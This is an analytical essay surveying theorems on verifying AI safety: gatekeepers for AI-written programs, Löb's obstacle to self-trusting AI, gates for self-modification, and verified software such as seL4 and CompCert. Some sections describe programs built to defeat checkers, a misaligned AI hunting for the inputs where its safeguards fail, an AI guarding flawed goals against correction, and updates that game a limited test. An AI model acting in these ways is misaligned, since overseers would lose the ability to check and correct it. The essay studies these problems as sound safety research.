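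Their conclusion does not follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem is about a procedure that has to be right about every program, including ones written to defeat it. It applies to accounting software as much as to AI, and people can still prove things about particular programs. The safety proof for the four-state traffic-light controller, for example, takes a few lines. Brcic and Yampolskiy noticed a similar problem with Yampolskiy's own proof that people cannot fully control a superhuman AI. The same reasoning would show that nobody can control another person or even themselves.

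Their second reason is that AIs operate in a physical world whose basic laws people do not fully know. This objection is unrelated to computability, and it is better because even the traffic-light proof assumes that the hardware works.

Computability theory implies that for any formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules that prove only true statements, some safe programs cannot be proved safe within it. If one such system contained a safety proof for every safe program, a computer could search through all possible proofs while also running the program and watching for harm. The search would eventually find a proof if the program were safe, and the run would eventually show harm if it were not. Together they would form the universal check that cannot exist. An AI could therefore be Friendly without anyone being able to prove it in the system they are using. This is a serious problem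 for someone who has to judge an unknown program, but less so for engineers writing their own, because they can choose one whose safety they know how to prove.

### Catching violations, confirming compliance

In an unreviewed preprint, Pérez-Acle studies what someone in the first position can do. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every entry must rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the evidence that a program opens the vault could be the number of steps it takes to do so, since a checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether the vault opens.

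The gatekeeper can eventually confirm any violation of the vault rule by running the program until the violation occurs. But no rulebook lets the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance. If one did, the gatekeeper could search for evidence of compliance while running the program to watch for a violation, and would always reach a verdict, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle shows that two other kinds of rule are harder still. A confidentiality rule requires the program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a line that the other hasn't, the second run may have stopped for good or may only be slow, so the gatekeeper cannot always confirm a leak. A response rule requires the program to eventually answer every customer. An answer today doesn't show that the next customer will get one, and a customer who is still waiting may yet receive an answer.

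| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the vault | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| Any of these rules over a fixed number of steps and customers | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about as long as running the program |

According to Pérez-Acle, evidence can confirm a requirement only if a finite record settles it for good. A record can confirm that a program opened the vault, because nothing the program does later can undo that, but it can't confirm that the program never opens the vault, since the next step may be the one that opens it. He advises rule writers to require visible acts, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. Such a rule is easier to certify, but a program can publish the statement and then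 do harm.

A minimum standard such as "never cause human extinction" is a prohibition, like the vault rule. Friendliness also includes positive duties, such as helping people who ask, and these are more like the response rule. Pérez-Acle makes the same point about Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Confirming a violation may also come too late, as it would if the method detected human extinction only when it happened.

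Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook will miss. The program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to certify it as safe, and opens the vault if it finds any. A rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program cannot certify this one, because the program would then open the vault. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is harmless. It is about as long as the rulebook plus a fixed amount of extra code. He built such programs against four simple rulebooks. None of the rulebooks certified the program built against it, and none of the programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

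Anyone who knows that the rulebook is reliable can follow this reasoning and see that the program is safe. They could add that fact to the rulebook, but the larger rulebook, like any reliable one, would miss some other safe program. Still, for any safe program, there is a possible reliable rulebook that certifies it.

### Building from proven parts

Engineers might avoid the problem by building only programs that they can prove safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose this in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024 preprint, cited elsewhere as a 2025 publication). They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, so they suggest starting with a few components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

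The argument assumes that someone has written a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and approves or rejects the output. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation, because each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations such as addition and multiplication. If its input has *L* bits, there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs, so engineers could in principle run the network on all of them and use the judge to check every output.

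That quickly becomes impractical, so Melo and colleagues suggest filtering the outputs instead. The judge checks each output while the system is running, and if it rejects one, the system replaces it with a harmless standard reply that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system gives then satisfies the judge, whatever the network does. This guarantees friendliness only if the judge captures human values, and writing such a judge is the specification problem again. A judge that checks outputs one at a time could also approve each step of a harmful plan.

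A language model may also never stop writing. It produces one piece of text at a time until it produces a marker that ends the reply, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. Developers solve this by capping the reply's length. But an agent calls the model repeatedly inside a larger loop, and that loop may run forever. Melo and colleagues would therefore require the whole system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps.

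Stopping is not enough by itself. A version of the Goldbach program that takes one even number as input and tests only that number stops on every input, but it is safe on all of them only if the conjecture is true. Checking every case also requires a limit on the size of the input, which Melo and colleagues assume for their neural networks. Engineers can also prove things about a system that never stops, such as the traffic-light controller, which repeats its four states forever.

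### Whether one design needs a universal guarantee

In another unreviewed preprint, Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting AI to finite machines that always halt only moves the problem. He relies on the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as the states of a computer and the steps that connect them.

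The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine, a logician can write a statement describing a complete run, including the starting position, the rules for each step, and a final step at which the machine stops. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine stops, so if the machine never stops, the statement's negation is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed every statement true in all finite structures would therefore confirm that a machine runs forever whenever it does, which no algorithm can do for every machine.

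Gumbau Mezquita concludes that people can certify one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. He thinks an AI needs the wider guarantee because it may change itself into a configuration nobody has checked.

Certifying an AI that keeps to one design does not require an algorithm of this kind. Its engineers have to prove one statement about one system, whereas Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that works for every statement. Even a claim about infinitely many finite systems can have a simple proof. For example, a road may have any number of crossroads, each with its own copy of the four-state controller. No state of the controller shows green both ways, so no crossroads on any such road ever will. Gumbau Mezquita's argument is stronger against an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction,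 a case he analyses separately.

He also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at the same time. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, and a complete one approves every safe system. Builders who use only designs they can prove safe have already given up completeness, so they can keep soundness and speed for the designs they choose.

### Finite machines and time limits

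Real computers have finite memories, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to them. A machine with *m* bits of memory, including the bits that track its place in the program, has at most 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without outside input and has not opened the vault, it must have returned to an earlier state. From there it can only repeat the same steps, so it will never open the vault.

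For 10 bits this means watching 1,024 steps. For 300 bits it means about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A phone has billions of bits. The question is decidable, meaning some procedure would always give the right answer, but intractable, because the procedure would take far too long.

A time limit has a similar effect. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who only needs to know whether a program will open the vault within a set number of steps. The gatekeeper can find out by running the program for that many steps, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be much faster and still be right about every program. For any checker, he constructs a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough, the program can do this before the limit. A checker that is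 always right must therefore take about the whole time limit on this program.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was always right, while the other seven were always wrong, including one that simulated half the allowed steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction. A gatekeeper who wants certainty about every program might as well run each one in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. A faster check has to make mistakes or sometimes decline to answer.

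*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, makes the stronger claim that verifying the safety of practical AI systems is coNP-complete. When the answer to a coNP problem is no, a short piece of evidence can quickly prove it. Here the evidence would be one input that makes the AI do harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP. No known method solves every case of them quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

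Yao's proof uses logical formulas built from true-or-false variables. Some formulas, such as "A or not A", are true whatever values the variables take, while others can be false, such as "A or B" when both are false. For any formula, Yao imagines an AI that takes values for the variables as input and acts safely only when they make the formula true. The AI is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is always true, and deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. With 100 variables, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs.

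Yao makes four assumptions. The proof needs only the first two, which are that the AI is flexible enough to represent such formulas and that "safe" means it never causes catastrophic harm on any input. The other two are that a higher error rate never lowers the risk and that society tolerates less error as AI grows more powerful. These are his reasons for thinking that the hard cases matter in practice.

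The proof covers less than Yao suggests. With *m* variables, it applies only to error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion, which he says is in the intractable range for complex systems. But one in a billion is below 1 in 2ᵐ only if there are 29 variables or fewer, and an ordinary computer can test every combination of that many variables (at most about 537 million). With more variables, engineers could test random inputs instead. About three billion trials without a failure would support 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, if the AI later meets inputs of the same kind.

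Yao has a reasonable answer to that last condition. He argues that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so tests on typical inputs would be misleading. He also points out that an AI making 1,000 decisions a second, with one failure in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. People might therefore demand a much lower failure rate, which would make random testing impractical. These are good reasons not to rely on testing alone, but they do not show that every useful AI is too hard to verify. coNP-completeness describes the worst cases, and engineers can try to build a system that avoids them.

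### How often the hard cases arise

Pérez-Acle measured how often random programs cause this kind of difficulty. He generated 2.2 million programs, 200,000 at each of 11 lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. The programs could do simple arithmetic, jump to another instruction, publish a value or perform the forbidden act. He ran them for various numbers of steps, up to 4,096, and compared the results with what he could establish by other means, such as showing that a program had entered a repeating cycle.

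Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test of 8 steps caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. At that length, a test of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Across all lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

Longer tests did not help as much with confidentiality. Regardless of its length, the test wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of the programs that kept the secret. Pérez-Acle traced these errors to programs whose two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test ended.

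Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper and seldom arises by chance. His experiment supports this for the random programs he could classify. He left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, and those may include many of the hardest cases. Random instructions are also a poor model of an advanced AI. An AI trying to get past the gatekeeper would submit programs more like the ones he built by hand.

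### Approving only some safe programs

A gatekeeper can be reliable even against such programs if it may turn away some safe ones. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it merely may admit. He proves that a reliable gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict is possible exactly when there is a list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden program, and a program can decide what is on that list. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough that evidence can confirm each program on the list.

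His simplest example is a list of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. All of them are harmless, and a checker can easily recognise them. More useful systems work on the same principle. The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, admits only programs it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a safety proof, which the computer checks before running the program.

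Such lists can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle tried very crude lists on all possible models of a small machine, using rules such as "admit anything that contains no forbidden action". The lists never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models they admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew from three states to five. For confidentiality, it fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. Better lists would admit more safe models, since exact classification is possible for machines this small.

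The designers of a Friendly AI need only one good design, not a way to approve every possible safe AI. None of these theorems rules out a good design, but they also don't show that a design simple enough to prove safe could be intelligent enough to be useful. Yudkowsky doubted in 2001 that it could.

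## What logic proves about an AI that rewrites itself

If an AI can rewrite itself, a safety proof for its original design is of lasting use only if the AI stays Friendly through every change. An AI with good goals has a reason to keep them, which suggests that it would stay Friendly. But it could still fail to keep them, and there are limits on what it can prove about a successor that reasons as it does.

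### Gandhi and the pill

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues extend the Gandhi example of 2001. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows would make him want to kill people. He would probably refuse it, because he judges the pill by his current goals. An AI would likewise reject a new version of itself with different goals, since that version would do less for the AI's current goals. Yudkowsky and his co-authors expected most goals to be stable in this way, provided that the AI correctly predicts what each change will do to it.

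That condition is hard to meet. Gandhi refuses the pill because he knows what it does, but he might swallow it if the bottle were mislabeled. The argument shows that the AI has a motive to preserve its goals, but not whether it has the skill to do so.

The argument applies equally to bad goals. A murderer who wants to keep killing would refuse a pill that made him peaceful. Yudkowsky and his co-authors warn that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. When an AI becomes able to rewrite itself, it has a reason to protect whatever flaws its goals contain at that point. Yudkowsky's 2001 design was meant to avoid this by making the AI uncertain about its goals, so that it would welcome correction. Some people hope that any roughly right AI would correct itself.

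The 2010 paper offers hope of a guarantee only about what an AI is trying to do. Inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov, could not have established that it would win, but could have shown that it searched for winning positions. An AI whose tactic fails can try another, but an AI that damages its own goals may no longer have any reason to repair them. It might have to make a million code changes in a row without once damaging its goals.

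### The arithmetic of a million changes

Suppose an AI makes a million changes to itself, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goals. The chance that all the changes go well is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000,000, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of no damage, the AI would need an error rate of about one in a hundred million per change. Testing could hardly establish a rate that low, because engineers would need about 300 million trial changes without an error to be 95% confident of it.

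Real changes would probably not be independent. If the AI checks them all with the same software, one hidden bug in that software could spoil thousands of changes or none. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of failing and all million succeed or fail together, the chance of any damage is also one in a million. The stricter target of one in a hundred million per change keeps the total risk to at most 1% whether or not the changes are independent, because the chance of at least one error can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

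Error correction would help too. If the AI or its programmers catch and reverse 99% of errors before they do harm, an error rate of one in a million is enough for a 99% chance of success. But some errors may damage the correction process itself. If one error in ten does that, the chance of avoiding all such errors is only about 90%, however well the process handles the rest.

An AI that keeps changing itself forever will not necessarily fail. If the first change has a 0.5% chance of error and each later change has half the chance of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1%. An AI might achieve something like this if it became better at checking its work as it became more intelligent. But the risk has to fall fast enough. If every change has the same chance of an uncorrected mistake, however small, and the changes are independent, the AI will eventually make one.

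Proof is attractive because a valid proof has no error rate. If the AI could prove that each change to itself preserves its goals, and the proofs' assumptions were true, a million changes would be as safe as one.

### Löb's theorem

The difficulty comes from a result the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that can describe their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes Löb's result as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

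For any statement X, we would like PA to prove that its own proofs of X can be trusted, that is, "if PA proves X, then X is true". Löb's theorem is that PA can prove this only if it already proves X. The proof uses a standard method to construct a statement S that refers to itself: "If PA proves S, then X is true."

1. Suppose PA proves S. Anyone can check a proof step by step, so PA also proves that it proves S. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of X. PA contains this whole line of reasoning, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then PA proves X".
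2. We assumed that PA proves "if PA proves X, then X is true". Joining the two statements gives "if PA proves S, then X is true".
3. But that is S, so PA has now proved S.
4. PA therefore proves that it proves S, and together with S this gives X.

Let X be "0 = 1". If PA could prove that any proof of "0 = 1" would be correct, it would prove that 0 = 1. So if PA is free of contradictions, it cannot prove that it is (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem).

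### Why an AI cannot vouch for its equal

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) applied this to self-modification in a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building successors like itself, repeating the same design like tiles on a floor.

A hypothetical traffic AI takes an action only after proving in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the action is safe. It is considering a faster successor that will follow the same rule. It could try to argue that the successor will be safe because it will act only on a proof in PA, and whatever PA proves is true. But the AI also works in PA, so it cannot prove that whatever PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions that PA already proves safe.

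The AI can't approve its successor on general grounds, even though both follow the same rule. It could try to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance, but then it would have done the successor's thinking, and there would be little point in building something smarter.

The obstacle concerns successors that rely on proof because no direct test is available. Suppose a successor instead checks a timetable's safety by stepping through its few states and looking for a double green light. PA can prove that this test works without any assumption about PA's reliability.

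A parent can also approve a successor that uses a weaker system. System 1 is PA plus the axiom that every action PA proves safe is safe. System 2 is system 1 plus the axiom that every action system 1 proves safe is safe, and so on. An AI using system 3 can approve a successor that uses system 2, which can approve one that uses system 1, which can approve one that uses PA. The AI that uses PA can still act, but it can't approve another successor that relies on proofs in PA.

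Designers who expect a million changes could start with system 1,000,000, which is not hard to define. But they would still have to fix the maximum number of handovers in advance, and each generation would reason in a weaker logic than its parent, even though self-improvement is meant to produce a better reasoner. The AI can't return to a stronger logic, because PA can't prove that system 1 is reliable either.

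### Partial remedies

One of the workarounds in the 2013 paper replaces the fixed countdown with an unspecified number, *k*. In simplified form, each AI acts only if it can prove that the world will stay safe for *k* more steps. An extra axiom lets it assume that whatever its successor proves about *k* is true of *k* − 1. One safe step by the parent and *k* − 1 safe steps under the successor add up to *k*, so the parent can approve the successor. Both use the same axioms, so the logic does not weaken from one AI to the next. An outsider who trusts those axioms can see that the result holds for every *k*, so the world stays safe permanently, but the AI itself can only conclude that the world stays safe for *k* steps.

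This works well for prohibitions and less well for tasks that have no deadline. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, and every version is satisfied if it can prove that its successor will make sure it gets pressed. Each version may then leave the job to the next, and none ever presses the button. Because of this problem, called the procrastination paradox, a logic with too much self-trust can be as dangerous as one with too little. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered their workarounds partial. They extended them only crudely to environments that involve chance, and left open how a self-modifying agent should reason about probabilities.

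Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares addressed the wider problem in 2015 in *Vingean Reflection*. The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who pointed out that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do. If you could predict every move of a better chess player, you would play as well as they do. An AI must therefore judge a smarter successor by its general properties, such as what it is trying to achieve. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed models in which agents do this by formal proof. They thought real AIs were unlikely to act only on proofs, but used these models because they knew of nothing better. The models do not explain how an AI should trust a successor when both are unsure of many mathematical facts.

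Scott Garrabrant and colleagues addressed that uncertainty in 2016 with logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The probabilities act as prices in a betting market, set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner that uses this method eventually learns to trust its own future beliefs. It also becomes almost certain, from experience, that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a given length, without having to prove that PA is consistent.

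Much is still missing from these results, which describe what happens after the reasoner has had a very long time to think. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport write in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that its early beliefs "can be almost anything", so an AI that rewrote itself early might rely on worthless estimates. Self-modification also requires a theory of what to do, and logical induction covers only what to believe. The earlier arithmetic applies to these probabilities too. An AI that is 99.9999% sure of each successor may have good reason to approve each handover, but it should not be sure that a million handovers will all go well.

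### Recent work on self-trust

Demski and colleagues study agents that choose actions by their expected results instead of by proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way, but he did not show that probabilistic agents would tile, and they don't always. An agent with a secure goal may still want to rewrite itself because its method of making decisions is poor.

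Their example involves a being that predicts people perfectly and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth half of $100 minus half of $10, or $45. After the coin lands heads, paying only loses you $10. An AI that decides based only on what it currently knows would then refuse. So before the toss, it would want to turn itself into an AI that pays, and its original way of deciding would not last.

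An AI that follows updateless decision theory does what it would have committed to before learning how the coin landed, so it pays and has no need to change itself. Demski and colleagues prove for two versions of the theory that such an AI never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The first version chooses what to do in every situation in one calculation. The proof requires only that results depend on what the AI does, not on how it is built. But nobody could build a powerful AI that plans all its actions in advance, and an AI that did so would never have to trust a later self.

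The second version makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between two buttons twice, with no memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice has less than a one-third chance of being green, it expects more money from choosing red. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself as the first version.

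The theorem for this version therefore assumes that such problems do not occur. It also assumes that each modification changes only one decision and never forces another modification. Finally, it assumes that the AI can estimate how good its best future action will be without knowing which action that is, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They call the limits on self-modification severe and present their results as sketches.

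*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated research note, relaxes the assumption about estimates. An error in the AI's estimate can increase its reason to modify itself by at most the size of the error. The note does not prove that the AI will tile. That would require the errors to shrink towards zero as the AI learns, for all the modifications it might make.

Another approach, in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), accepts that a system cannot fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. This avoids the obstacle created by Löb's theorem, but the guarantee expires, and someone has to renew it with each new version.

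None of this proves that a mind as complex as a modern AI would keep its goals. Even a perfect tiling theorem would apply equally to a Friendly AI and one with harmful goals.

### Choosing changes by test score

Builders of self-improving systems generally do without such proofs. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes recent coding agents that edit their own code and favour the edits that score best on programming benchmarks. The researchers found that an agent's benchmark score does not reliably predict how well its later modifications will turn out.

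Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, an unreviewed preprint, study the "gate" that accepts or rejects each change. They prove that a gate that always reaches a verdict cannot accept every real improvement and reject everything else. As in Turing's proof, the counterexample is a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Letting the gate toss coins doesn't help, since it still can't be right at least two-thirds of the time about every candidate. If it could, a computer could work through all the possible coin tosses and give the majority verdict, which would always be right.

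A gate can still avoid accepting bad updates, if only by rejecting every update. It can also judge updates perfectly if the standard is a score on a test of limited length rather than real performance. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one raises the test score and lowers real performance.

Suppose an AI will face 1,000 kinds of situation and the test covers 100 of them. The first version handles 50 of the tested kinds and all 900 others. Each update passes the gate because it adds one tested kind, but it also loses ten untested ones. After 50 updates the AI has a perfect test score, but it handles only 500 kinds of situation instead of 950.

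### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a fixed rule that turns every program into its next version. The next version's behaviour depends only on the present version's behaviour. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its safety status (safe or unsafe) will stay the same.

The conditions are that a program that never produces anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under the rule, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Keeping the same safety status is then a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so Rice's theorem applies. The result also holds if the idle program counts as safe and stays safe.

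He concludes that even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next change. This does not follow, as his own example shows. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification deletes its answers for all inputs except 0, so every safe program becomes unsafe. If we know the program is safe now, an algorithm that always outputs "no" correctly predicts whether it will be safe after the change.

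For some other rules his conclusion is true. Suppose a harmless program only prints the description of a machine, and a rule makes its next version run that machine and open the vault if the machine ever stops. We may know that the first program is harmless, but predicting whether the next version is harmless would require solving the halting problem. So an AI that may change itself in any way can make changes whose safety no general method can predict.

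A system's behaviour can keep changing and the system can still have a lasting certificate of safety, although Gumbau Mezquita also claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have one. Suppose a traffic controller repeats the same four states forever and learns from the traffic how long each green light should last. Its behaviour may never settle, but it never shows green in both directions because it cannot change the order or content of the states. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem need not apply when designers restrict changes in this way, but says that the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself.

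### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

Designers could allow much broader changes by applying proof-carrying code to self-modification. A small, fixed checker would install a new version only if it came with a valid proof that the version meets the safety specification and cannot alter the checker. If the first version is safe and the proof system proves only true statements, every later version is safe too, whatever the AI proposes.

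Gumbau Mezquita's theorem does not rule this out. The checker only has to confirm that each step of a proof is valid, which a simple program can do, rather than predict whether an arbitrary change is safe. The theorem also requires a modification that makes a safe program unsafe, and this system never carries one out. The system will reject some good changes because their proofs are too long to find or do not exist. The self-contradicting candidate of Moser and colleagues would be one of them, since it performs well only when the gate rejects it.

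He objects that repeating the check after each change has no general guarantee of correctness. This is a fair objection to testing, since he shows that a program can behave correctly on every input a tester looks at and wrongly on all the others. But a proof about the program's code can cover infinitely many inputs at once, so his example does not defeat a proof checker. He also points out that a new version may act before anyone has finished checking it. Keeping the old version running, or stopping the system, until the check is complete would prevent this, but could be slow.

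A proof checker can supervise an AI without an endless series of supervisors above it. Gumbau Mezquita argues that only a general AI can adequately supervise another general AI, so each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of code can check an argument that took a superintelligence a year to discover. People can examine that code, and they have to do so only once because the checker doesn't rewrite itself.

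Löb's theorem limits what such a system can prove. The people who build it can conclude that every future version will be safe, because they assume from outside that the proof system is reliable, but the AI cannot prove this within that proof system. That limit is harmless as long as each proof only has to cover the new version's behaviour and the protection of the checker. If the specification also required proof that all later versions would be safe, the AI would have to prove its own logic reliable, and the checker might never accept another change. The AI also can't use the checker to justify replacing it with one that accepts proofs in a stronger logic, so people would have to decide on that replacement.

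## What formally verified software has guaranteed

A checker that installs only proven changes is of little use unless somebody can write the proofs. Programmers have written such proofs for systems much larger than a traffic-light controller. They use formal verification, which means stating exactly what a program must do and then proving that its code does it, with a computer checking every step. The two best-known results are seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert, a compiler. Researchers who later looked for bugs in verified software found none in the proven logic, but they found serious ones where that logic interacted with something unproven.

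### An operating-system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented a proof that seL4, a small kernel, always follows its specification. They believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel at different levels of detail. An abstract specification states what each request to the kernel achieves, but not how. An executable specification, which a tool generated from a working prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code that runs. The proof shows that every step of the C code matches a step in the executable specification, which matches a step in the abstract one. For instance, when a program asks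 the kernel to delete an object, the abstract specification just removes it, whereas the C code has to clean up the references to it in memory, and both must end in matching states.

The team spent most of its effort proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type.

If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes or loops forever, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request. The proof assumes nothing about the programs that run on the kernel, which may do anything to the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. Such a kernel could therefore help confine an AI that nobody understands. But it enforces only the permissions that people set, and an AI with permission to send messages could still persuade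 someone to do harm.

Student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying the code in earnest, and verification exposed another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but some of these could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

Changing a proven program can require a lot of new proof work. One new feature changed less than 5% of the kernel's code, but it broke earlier assumptions about when the kernel could create and delete certain objects, and proving everything again took about a person-year. A simpler addition, which bundled several existing operations into one, needed less than a week of proof work. For an AI that rewrites itself, the work needed for each new proof would likewise depend less on the length of the change than on how many established facts it affects.

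Klein and colleagues accept that the code will reproduce any mistake in the specification. They argue that people are more likely to notice mistakes in the specification than in the C code, because the specification uses simpler concepts and is about a third of the size when both are written in the same notation.

### A compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, it can turn a proven program into a faulty one. Leroy proved in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that whenever the CompCert compiler produces a translation, the translation behaves as the original program does, provided the original never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of a list. CompCert translates in 14 passes, and Leroy proved each pass separately before joining the results.

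He points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, as the traffic controller that always shows red satisfies its specification. People have to find out by ordinary testing whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

One pass uses a method that might also work with an untrusted AI. A processor has only a few storage slots called registers, and the compiler must assign values to them so that two values needed at the same time never share one. A good assignment is hard to find but easy to check. CompCert uses unproven code to find an assignment and a small proven checker to test it. If the check fails, CompCert stops, so a bug in the search can make the compiler fail but cannot make it produce wrong code.

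| | seL4 in 2009 | CompCert in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code | About 5,900 lines in the language of Coq, a proof assistant |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, including libraries | About 32,000 lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years for the proof and 2.2 for the design and code | About 3 person-years altogether |
| Left to trust | The compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware | The formal descriptions of C and of the processor, the parser, the assembler and linker, the tools that built the compiler, and Coq |

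Both projects have since shortened their lists of assumptions. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes a proof that seL4's compiled binary code correctly implements the C code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, users no longer have to trust the compiler or linker on the processors the proof covers. They still have to trust the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the handling of caches.

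The developers of the seL4 kernel have also proved that it can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability (Heiser, 2026). The seL4 Foundation has announced that the security proofs are complete for 64-bit Arm processors. The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which the time a program takes to do something reveals a secret.

CompCert gained a proven parser in 2014 and a proven type checker in 2015. In March 2026, 18 years after its first public release, it passed qualification for a computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 passenger aircraft, according to CompCert's project page. The project describes the qualification as a huge effort.

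### Looking for bugs in proven software

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports the best test of CompCert's guarantee. The researchers spent three years feeding random programs to 11 compilers. They generated the programs with Csmith, a tool they wrote to produce C programs with only one correct result. Each program calculates with its variables and prints a number that summarises them. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's version printed a different number from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

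"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler tested sometimes crashed on valid programs and sometimes silently compiled them into wrong code.

CompCert was on that list. One test program checked whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1. This is always true, but the code CompCert produced evaluated it as false. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which nobody had proved correct. Two others occurred because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor omitted the limit on the size of a number in a certain instruction. CompCert sometimes wrote a number that was too big, and the assembler, the program that handles the next stage, rejected it.

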